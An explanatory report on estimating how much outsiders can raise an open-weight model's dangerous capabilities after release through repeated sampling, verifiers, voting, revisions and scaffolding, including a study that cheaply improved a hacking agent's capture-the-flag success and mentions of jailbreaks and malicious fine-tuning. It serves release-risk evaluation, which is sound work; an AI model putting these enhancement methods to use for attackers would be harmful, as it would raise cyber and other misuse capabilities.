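# Estimating how far outsiders can raise an open-weight model's dangerous capabilities with search and scaffolding

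## The release decision and the quantity to be estimated

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet; these models are called hosted, or closed. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download and run, and these models, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, are called open-weight. Before publishing, a careful developer tests whether the model could give serious help with dangerous tasks, such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, and compares the result with a danger threshold. But the result describes the model as its testers ran it in the weeks before release. Outsiders can run the same weights for years afterwards, with more attempts per task, better software around the model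 and more computing power. How much these could raise the model's dangerous capabilities, and whether a developer can estimate that in advance, is an open problem in AI safety.

### Why the estimate has to come before release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that distinguish open-weight models. More people can get them, users can adapt them more freely, users can run them on their own hardware, the developer cannot revoke access, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate their use. The first three account for most of the benefits, such as making research reproducible and letting hospitals keep patient data in house. The last two make it harder for the developer to respond if it discovers a dangerous capability after release.

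Suppose that six months after a model's release, somebody publishes an agent design that doubles its score on hacking tasks. If the model is hosted, its developer can search its logs for the new technique, close accounts, cap usage, add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't take these steps for copies that outsiders run themselves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggest that a developer that can oversee how its model is used may need less caution in advance, because it can interrupt a risky enhancement when one appears.

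*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

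A developer keeps some influence after releasing a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that halting downloads can slow a harmful model's spread and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Neither step removes the copies people already have, and users can easily disable any content filter that ships with the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, so waiting preserves both options. An open-weight developer also has to foresee, before release, problems that monitoring might have caught after a hosted launch.

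### One task, attempted once and then many times

A harmless example shows where later gains come from. Suppose the task is to write a short function that merges overlapping appointments in a calendar, and the model gets it right in one attempt out of five. A tester who runs many trials, allowing one attempt in each, records a success rate of 20%.

Without changing the model's weights, somebody can write a small program that asks the model for twenty separate attempts at a coding task, runs each against a test suite (a list of inputs with known correct outputs) and returns the first one that passes. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of the twenty is correct is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%.

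The example illustrates most of the subject's main terms. Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show the most it can do on a task. The program that does the asking, running and collecting is a scaffold, or harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, plans and repeated attempts. The test suite is a verifier, which is a program, model or person that judges whether a candidate solution works. The whole procedure is a simple form of inference-time search, which uses extra computation when the model is used to generate, compare and revise candidate solutions without changing the weights. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so here pass@1 is 20% and pass@20 is 98.8%.

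Each additional attempt in a search uses more tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write on one task. If each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, the chance of success is 20% with a budget of 5,000 tokens, 59% with 20,000, 89% with 50,000 and 98.8% with 100,000. Plotting measured performance against the computation used per task gives a capability curve, and a tester who stops at 5,000 tokens sees only its left end.

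The example depends on two conditions. First, the user needs the test suite. Without it, they would have to pick one of the twenty programs at random, and because about four work, they would succeed one time in five, the same as with a single attempt. Second, the model must have some chance of writing a correct program, or more attempts won't help. A better scaffold might relax the second condition by feeding each failed test back to the model, so that the next attempt starts from an error message. The simple formula then no longer applies.

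Davidson and colleagues describe how DeepMind's AlphaCode generated thousands of candidate programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten of the rest. A 300-million-parameter version with a million samples per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand, although the larger version took about 100 times as much computation to train.

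### Headroom and the release test

A model's capability score is therefore a function C(w, s, b, t) of the weights w, the scaffold s, the budget b and the date t, rather than a single number. The developer fixes w permanently at release, but other people control s, b and t.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares several scaffolds on a benchmark of assistant tasks, describes scores from a single scaffold as "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". The date also matters because it determines which scaffolds exist, which tools they can call, how many tokens a dollar buys, and which people or models can write the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model studied a type of task once and wrote a scaffold for a weaker model to run. Over 72 runs the gains were large and reliable, and the best scaffolds fixed about 83% of the errors the weaker model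 had made alone. The tasks were puzzles about who believes what about whom, which have a regular structure that a scaffold can spell out, so the figure may not carry over to less regular tasks. The method is still worrying for a release decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about a year, so there is usually a stronger model to write the scaffold on the day of release, and an even stronger one will exist a year later.

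Headroom is the gap between the capability measured before release and what outsiders could later reach with the same weights through search and scaffolding:

headroom = max C(w, s, b, t) − C(w, s₀, b₀, t₀)

Here s₀, b₀ and t₀ are the scaffold, budget and date of the developer's own test, and the maximum runs over the scaffolds, budgets and dates open to outsiders. The release test is then an inequality:

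measured capability + headroom < danger threshold

If the threshold is a score of 60% on some test and the developer measured 35%, the release passes only if later gains stay under 25 points. The measured score plus later gains is, by definition, the maximum score reached later. Splitting that maximum in two separates what the developer knows from what it has to estimate. In practice, a developer picks a safety margin between measured capability and the threshold to allow for headroom and error. The margin is adequate if it is at least as large as the two combined. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a buffer in 2023 and pointed to an early form of it at Anthropic, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time.

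The measured score should be treated as a floor, because a failure shows only that one scaffold with one budget did not succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failed task may mean the model ran out of budget, and that if scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluation has captured only part of what the model can do. A flat curve is less reassuring than it looks, since turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long histories can all flatten it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits its elicitation setup as a claim about a testing configuration. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show a system is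 dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

The floor can also be too high, because test answers may have leaked into the training data or the model may have been lucky on a small set of tasks. That is one reason the margin has to cover error as well as headroom. Refusals lower the score for a reason outsiders can remove, so if the baseline includes them, the headroom will mix the removal of safeguards with real gains in skill. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks developers to give their testers versions of the model that need no jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals), which avoids this problem.

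### Whose headroom, at what cost, and by when

The maximum capability an outsider could reach means little without limits on the outsider's resources, because somebody with unlimited money and time could train a better model from scratch. An estimate therefore has to specify an actor, a budget and a period, and these choices can change the answer from negligible to near certain.

If a model succeeds at a hard task once in a thousand attempts, and a verifier can recognize a success, then pass@5 is 0.5%, pass@100 is 9.5% and pass@5,000 is 99.3%. At an assumed $10 an attempt, 5, 100 and 5,000 attempts cost $50, $1,000 and $50,000. Zhang, in a taxonomy submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026, asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects what a given attacker can sustain, and finds that a "meaningful portion" of developers' safety policies leave such questions unanswered. Zhang describes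 an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and the time the attacker will spend. The financial tiers break at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, based partly on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost under $50,000. Even a group in that low-budget tier could pay for the 5,000 attempts in the example.

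Zhang also read the safety policies of twelve developers to see which kinds of attackers they considered. The startup Magic was unusually specific, describing a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute. Others wrote only "well-resourced" or "low-skilled". DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose open-weight models make the question most pressing, had largely not published anything similar.

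The taxonomy does not produce a headroom figure, and some of its tiers are rough. For time, Zhang combines terrorists' planning periods with the number of days intruders stay in a network before detection, and concedes that these are different phases of an operation. (Zhang calls this attribute "time horizon", a term AI evaluators mostly use for the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.) The taxonomy includes how long one attacker works but leaves out how long the rest of the world has had to improve the tools. Even an attacker who spends a single afternoon in 2028 starts with the scaffolds available that year.

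Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, use a coarser scheme with four kinds of actor:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone. They rely on existing software for running models, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single machine's worth of serious computing power and use public tools for fine-tuning and model editing.
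- Professional teams can fine-tune a model fully, build agents around it and optimize the whole system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team.

They consider what passes between these tiers more important than any one tier. In their example, a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the altered weights, which ordinary users then download. A scaffold is at least as easy to share, because it is ordinary code and far smaller than a weight file. An estimate for ordinary users therefore cannot assume that they have only scaffolds they could write themselves. It should assume that they have the best scaffold anyone has published by the date in question and run it on a budget they can afford.

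The tiers still matter to some extent because budgets differ. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much hardware to run and fine-tune that the added risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This argument is stronger for fine-tuning than for search, because users can pay commercial hosts to run open-weight models for many attempts without buying the hardware. Hosts can in principle monitor for misuse, which users can avoid by running a model on their own computers.

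### Fine-tuning, and marginal risk

Headroom as defined here excludes gains from fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. Search leaves the published weights unchanged, however much of it is done. The verifier may be a fine-tuned copy of the model, and the gain still counts as search as long as the weights that generate the solutions stay the same.

In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training computation and was done once, whereas search sometimes multiplied the computation needed to run the model by a hundred on every task. The gains from fine-tuning and search can overlap, though. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already accessible behavior more likely from training that widens the set of behaviors a model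 can reach. The first kind of training may produce improvements that repeated sampling would have found anyway, so adding the two gains risks counting one improvement twice.

Developers have so far paid more attention to fine-tuning than to search and scaffolding. In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further before release to see how dangerous an adversary could make it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and calls it malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want developers to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, and they also name fine-tuning as the way to reach it. Search and scaffolding can raise the same envelope without any training.

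The release inequality concerns absolute risk, the total that a model makes possible. Many release decisions depend instead on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework around this comparison because a model that only repeats what a web search provides adds little danger, and they found that most past studies had not made the comparison properly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts the comparison as useful but calls it a "slippery slope" as a basis for open-weight releases. If each release can add five points of risk to the last, ten releases can add fifty, though no single comparison shows more than five. A provider can also withdraw a closed model that served as the baseline, while the open model compared with it stays available.

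Headroom complicates the comparison further, because a new scaffold usually works with older models too. If it improves the new model and its predecessors by the same amount, absolute risk rises but marginal risk doesn't change. If the new model makes better use of a large budget, marginal risk rises as well, and a comparison at a small budget won't show the increase. McFadyen and colleagues found signs of this second case in closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. At large budgets, newer generations usually scored higher and solved harder tasks.

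## What sampling, checking and search can add in theory

In the calendar example, the model succeeded one time in five. Tasks that a model almost never completes matter more for a release decision, because a short test usually records them as failures.

### Repeated attempts at one task

The calendar calculation works for any success rate p. All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

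pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this gives a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and 95% in three hundred. For any small p, about 1/p attempts give a 63% chance and about 3/p give 95%. A tester who makes ten attempts at the 1% task will see only failures nine times out of ten.

In practice nobody knows p. A tester makes n attempts, counts c successes and estimates pass@k from those two numbers. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so overestimates and underestimates of p don't cancel out. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that is now standard:

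pass@k ≈ 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

Here choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those k-attempt groups with no success. With two successes in 200 attempts, the estimator gives a pass@100 of 75%, while the naive method gives 63%.

The estimator cannot give pass@k for k larger than n, the number of attempts made, and it gives a task with no successes a score of zero. That score can be far too low: if p = 3%, a hundred attempts will all fail about 5% of the time, even though the true pass@100 is 95%.

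### Why a varied set of tasks gives a slow power law

A benchmark contains many tasks, each with its own p. The average of pass@k over the tasks is the share that at least one of k attempts solves, which researchers call coverage. Putting the average success rate into the formula for one task can greatly overstate coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with an average success rate of 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this method overstates coverage whenever tasks differ in difficulty. They also show that, as k grows, coverage levels off at the share of tasks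 the model has some chance of solving.

The approach to that limit is slow, and the reason is easiest to see if p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When α is small, many tasks crowd close to p = 0. After k attempts, the tasks with p well above 1/k are nearly all solved and the tasks with p well below 1/k are nearly all unsolved. The share of tasks with p below 1/k is roughly proportional to k^(−α), so the unsolved share falls at that rate too. The exact result for large k is

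unsolved share ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial, and the factor in front of k^(−α) does not depend on k.

With α = 0.3, a tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unsolved share by 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50. If 40% of tasks are unsolved after 100 attempts, about 20% remain after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. By contrast, the chance that a single task with p = 1% remains unsolved drops from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000.

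Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had found this slow curve in data before there was a good explanation for it. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem in mathematics and coding, and found that coverage often fits

coverage ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b))

with a and b both positive. When coverage is close to 100%, the unsolved share is about a · k^(−b), so b plays the role of α. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the individual problems and found that each one followed the fast exponential curve, although their average followed the power law. They then proved that a power law with exponent b appears if and only if (under mild conditions) the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). The hardest tasks therefore determine how fast the curve rises at large budgets.

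Their fits for Pythia, an older family of open-weight models, differ widely by model size. On MATH, the 12-billion-parameter version has a = 4.11 and b = 0.37, which gives 1.6% coverage with one attempt, 47% with a hundred and 87% with ten thousand. The 70-million-parameter version has a = 8.03 and b = 0.19, which gives 0.03%, 4% and 26% for the same numbers of attempts.

Sampling can also let a weak model outperform stronger ones. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, Brown and colleagues raised the share solved by the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o, for under a third of the price.

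The law has exceptions. It fits one model's results on formal proofs poorly, and every Pythia model scored zero on a set of competitive programming problems even after 10,000 attempts. The formula also tends to 100% as k grows, which is impossible if some tasks are out of reach. (Whether such fits can predict budgets nobody has tried is a question for the section on forecasting.)

Headroom depends on which of the two curves applies. A benchmark score rises along the slow curve, but an attacker with a single fixed goal is on the fast one. The attacker's p is unknown, and they may go from almost certain failure to almost certain success with at most a hundred times as many attempts.

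### What a faulty verifier costs

For the MATH results, researchers used an answer key to pick out the correct samples. An outsider working on a new problem has no answer key and must rely on a verifier that makes mistakes.

Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. Each attempt then produces an accepted answer with probability q = τp + f(1 − p), and a correct accepted answer with probability τp. If somebody makes k attempts and submits one accepted answer at random, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct one is

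(τp / q) · (1 − (1 − q)^k)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It doesn't contain k, so no amount of sampling improves it. With p = 1% and a verifier that accepts every correct answer, the numbers are:

| Attempts | Success with a perfect verifier | Success with a 1% false-positive rate |
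|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

If a model solves a task on 1% of attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong however many attempts the user makes. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 91% of accepted answers would be right. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a harder task that the model solves on only 0.1% of attempts, 9% would be right. The verifier's false-positive rate therefore has to be well below the model's success rate, which is most demanding on the hard tasks where search can add the most. Wrongly rejecting correct answers does less harm. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but misses half of the right ones, the user needs about twice as many attempts.

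At ten attempts the two columns are nearly identical, so a small trial would not reveal the ceiling. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves the broader point that, when the verifier is imperfect, results at low compute do not in general determine results at high compute.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. It used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden test suite to judge whether programs were correct. One faulty program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also rounded decimals down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several weak models, the share of accepted programs that were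 correct was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so even unlimited sampling could not have raised them to GPT-4o's level.

The same analysis also considers a penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty for submitting a wrong program is four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. This is because the tasks still unsolved after the first few attempts are mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. This limit applies to some kinds of misuse more than others, since an attacker who loses little by trying a program that doesn't work has no reason to stop at five.

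In October 2026 Iyengar repeated part of the analysis and found that the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the original tests rises with its ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch but it makes fewer of them. If the strong model were right 90% of the time and the weak one 10% (rates assumed for illustration), about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak one's.

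Stroebl and colleagues relied on tests written by people and left open what happens when a model writes them. *Verification Trap* (2026) suggests that adding more tests won't make up for errors the tests share. In a setting where the task contained a false premise, going from 5 to 30 model-written tests barely reduced wrong selections, because the tests rested on the same faulty evidence. Using more judges has a similar weakness. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems, and replacing one verdict with the majority of nine changed success by at most 0.3 points. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine verdicts raised success by as much as 4.8 points.

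These limits don't give a developer much reassurance about hacking. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that success in many cyber tasks is easy to recognize, because it means gaining access or recovering hidden information. The ceiling can also rise after release, with no change to the published weights, if a better verifier becomes available, such as a stronger model that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

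### Choosing an answer by vote

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier. The user samples many answers and takes the most common one. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the probability of the right answer beating a rival wrong one then approaches 1 if the right answer is likelier, and 0 if it is less likely.

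Voting over many samples can therefore make a model that is right 30% of the time almost always right or almost always wrong. If its errors are scattered over dozens of answers, the vote will be right. If 40% of its samples give the same wrong answer, adding votes makes the wrong result more certain, even as pass@k rises towards 100%.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 samples, while the largest improvement from voting or from a reward model (a model trained to score answers) was from 40.5% to 41.4%. OpenAI's pre-release tests, covered later, also include a flat voting result.

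Voting can become less accurate with more samples. Suppose every question on a benchmark has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the rest. One sample gives 62.5% accuracy and a vote of three gives 64.6%. With 25 votes, accuracy falls to 58%, and with more it approaches 50%, because the vote becomes reliably right on the easy half and reliably wrong on the hard half. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported this rise and fall on mixed sets of tasks. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither the level of agreement nor the model's token-by-token uncertainty predicted which problems these would be.

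Newer models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two open-weight Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning also reduced the number of problems where the model was mostly wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the main mathematics set, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in either mode. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

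Replacing the majority vote's answer after more reasoning or checking can also introduce errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts "rescues", where the new answer corrects an error, separately from "regressions", where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, because the change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between them.

Voting also works only when separate samples can give the same answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two working programs or two long plans will rarely be identical, so an outsider without a verifier gains little from sampling alone on open-ended dangerous tasks.

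### Trees, revisions and longer reasoning

The methods so far treat each attempt as a whole. A tree search checks partial solutions, continues the promising ones and drops the rest, which can greatly reduce the work needed. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so a success takes about 10,000 steps on average. If a perfect verifier checks every step, the model needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 steps in all.

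An imperfect step verifier loses much of this advantage because its errors accumulate. If 5% of the steps it accepts are wrong, a ten-step solution is sound 60% of the time and a fifty-step solution 8% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* finds that apparently harmless errors in a learned step verifier can make standard methods fail catastrophically, and studies backtracking (returning to an earlier step) as a remedy.

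Revision uses the result of one attempt to improve the next. If p_1, p_2 and so on are the success rates of successive attempts, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k)

Ten independent attempts at p = 1% have a 9.6% chance of at least one success. If an error message from the first attempt raises the rate to 5% for the other nine, that chance rises to 38%. The success rate can also fall in later attempts. Wei and colleagues observe that agents sometimes get stuck in one direction and repeat the same command, and that more rounds of interaction won't easily fix this. Brown and colleagues kept every attempt isolated from the others and named feedback as an obvious improvement, so their curves describe a deliberately simple kind of search.

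A user with a fixed token budget has to divide it between parallel attempts and serial work, meaning revisions or longer reasoning. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the best mix depends on a question's difficulty. Choosing the mix by difficulty could beat plain parallel sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation.

The case for serial reasoning is strongest where each step depends on the last. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) show that one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones on constructed problems about whether points in a network are connected. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) likewise found, in a test of long tasks, that voting over parallel answers from the open-weight model Gemma 3 gave a small gain, far less than letting the model reason step by step with the same number of tokens.

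*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), by contrast, found that accuracy could fall when three small reasoning models were pushed to continue past the point where they would have stopped. With 16,000 tokens per question, parallel chains of thought were about 22% more accurate than telling the model to wait and think more. The two sets of results don't really conflict, because serial computation helps while there are steps left to do, but extending a finished argument mostly adds chances to abandon a right answer. A tester who tries only one way of using the token budget can easily see no improvement as the budget grows, even when another way would have improved performance.

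### Tasks that can and cannot be reset

All of these calculations assume that the task is the same on every attempt. Wei and colleagues call environments where this holds non-stateful, such as a file analyzed on one's own computer, and environments where it doesn't stateful, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. They set k = 1 for stateful environments because the attacker cannot restore the target to its original condition.

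Real cases often fall in between, where a failure leaves some chance of trying again. If each failed attempt ends the opportunity with probability d, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p = 1% and d = 10%, the chance of eventual success is 9%, no matter how much computing power the attacker has. With d = 50%, it is 2%. On a task that can be reset, the same model would almost surely succeed eventually.

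An attacker can get around this limit either by finding many identical targets, so that a failure at one leaves the others untouched, or by rehearsing. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who study a target, build a copy of it, improve their agent on the copy and then make one real attempt. All the search happens on the copy, so the result depends on how closely the copy matches the target. Resetting a copy also has drawbacks. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports that restoring a saved virtual machine is slow and takes a lot of storage, while replaying the earlier actions is prone to errors.

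If a benchmark gives the agent a fresh environment for every attempt, its pass@k may overstate what an attacker could do to a live, defended target without a copy to practice on.

### The bound on selection

A method that draws k samples and returns one of them can be right only if at least one of the k is right, so its success rate cannot exceed pass@k, the success rate with a perfect verifier. This limit applies to voting, reward models, AI judges and any selection method invented after release. A developer with an answer key can measure it directly, without guessing which verifiers outsiders will have in two years.

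Automatic graders make mistakes, so the measured limit can be wrong. It is too low when tests reject correct solutions and too high when wrong solutions pass by luck. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In their programming contest set, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

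It also applies to one value of k at a time. For any task with p above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, so the limit excludes nothing unless a budget caps k. The title of Brown and colleagues' paper refers to the old joke about monkeys at typewriters, because a model that gives every possible text some tiny probability will eventually write the right one.

The most serious gap is that the limit holds only for k samples from one model with one prompt, one set of tools and one scaffold. It does not hold for a scaffold that feeds errors back, divides the task into checked steps, adds a tool or merges parts of several failed attempts, because the final answer need not be among the original k samples. Suppose a model has no chance of solving a task without a debugger and a 5% chance per attempt with one. A developer who tests without the debugger will correctly measure a pass@10,000 of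 zero, but an outsider who adds it will have a 99% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. No known formula predicts how much a better scaffold can raise p, the chance of success per attempt, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

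## Experiments that change the agent around a fixed model

The basic experiment runs the same tasks on the same weights and changes only the software around them. METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran an early version with GPT-4 on 195 tasks, ranging from repairing servers to answering science questions. With a basic scaffold that could do little more than run commands, the model completed 30% of them. METR then added tools, reworked the prompts and trained a reward model to choose among eight candidate actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance. OpenAI's post-training, which turned the raw model into a usable assistant, had raised the success rate with the same basic scaffold from 5% to 30%.

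METR tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model competently, although it still expected "substantial headroom to remain". GPT-4 is long obsolete, and only two of the 195 tasks came from a hacking site, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Two ready-made scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than the basic one with the same model. This side result has held up better, and it shows that a scaffold can hide capability as well as add to it.

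### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

Wei and colleagues studied how far an attacker with a small budget could improve an open-weight model's hacking ability. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in an existing scaffold, the NYU CTF agent, and removed the option to give up.

The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent studies files to find a hidden string, the flag. Most of the results come from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a contest for high school students. Ten were unsolvable because of dead servers, missing files or images the model could not view. The researchers split the other 90 into 54 development puzzles, for improving the agent, and 36 test puzzles of matching difficulty. They also used 200 puzzles from New York University's annual contest and the 40 puzzles of Cybench, which come from four other contests.

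The attacker could spend eight GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, at a rental cost of under $36, and got no help from people or stronger models. Wei and colleagues imposed this last restriction so that they could attribute any improvement to the model itself. They tried five methods:

- Repeated sampling starts the puzzle again from scratch until an attempt succeeds.
- More interaction rounds let a single attempt run longer. In each round the agent issues a command and gets the result, and the standard limit was 20 rounds.
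- Prompt refinement has the model review its last failed attempt and write short advice (one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try), which the scaffold adds to the next attempt's instructions.
- Workflow refinement has the model rewrite part of the scaffold's own code. The attacker tests each version on the development puzzles and keeps the best.
- Self-training fine-tunes the model on its own 33 successful attempts at the development puzzles. It is the only one of the five that changes the weights, so its gain doesn't count as headroom.

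Their average counts of unsolved test puzzles translate into these success rates:

| Method | Change | Success rate | Gain in points | Relative gain | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 1 to 10 attempts | 58.1% to 80.6% | 22.5 | 39% | about 2.4 |
| Prompt refinement | 1 to 10 attempts | 55.0% to 81.4% | 26.4 | 48% | about 5.3 |
| Workflow refinement | 2 revisions | 55.0% to 63.3% | 8.3 | 15% | about 5.5 |
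| More rounds | 20 to 30 rounds | 55.0% to 58.1% | 3.1 | 6% | 2.5 for 40 rounds |
| Self-training (changes the weights) | 5 passes over the data | 55.0% to 53.3% | −1.7 | −3% | 7.1 |

For the first two methods, eight GPU-hours allow up to 33 plain attempts or 15 with refined prompts, assuming every attempt within a method takes the same compute. In practice, later attempts take less because the attacker can skip puzzles the agent has already solved.

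### What "more than 40%" is relative to

The study's best-known result is an improvement of "more than 40%" within the budget. The baseline is the unmodified agent's 58% success rate with a single attempt, so the claim means reaching at least 81%, a gain of about 23 points. (A gain of 40 points would mean 98%.)

The claim also compares many attempts with one, though developers often allow many in their own tests. Wei and colleagues list 12 attempts for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer that had given the Qwen agent ten attempts would have measured about 81% before release, and refining the prompts between those attempts would have added less than one point. Only a developer that tested single attempts would have missed most of the 40% gain.

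Wei and colleagues rank prompt refinement as the riskiest of the five methods, but their counts support this only weakly. For the same number of attempts, its lead over plain repetition was always less than one puzzle out of 36, and each refined attempt takes about twice as much GPU time. Five refined attempts take about 2.7 GPU-hours and leave 8.0 puzzles unsolved, while ten plain attempts take about 2.4 GPU-hours and leave 7.0. Refinement started from a worse set of first attempts, so its real advantage may be larger. The same unmodified agent produced both starting rates, 55% and 58%, which suggests that rerunning it can change the result by about one puzzle.

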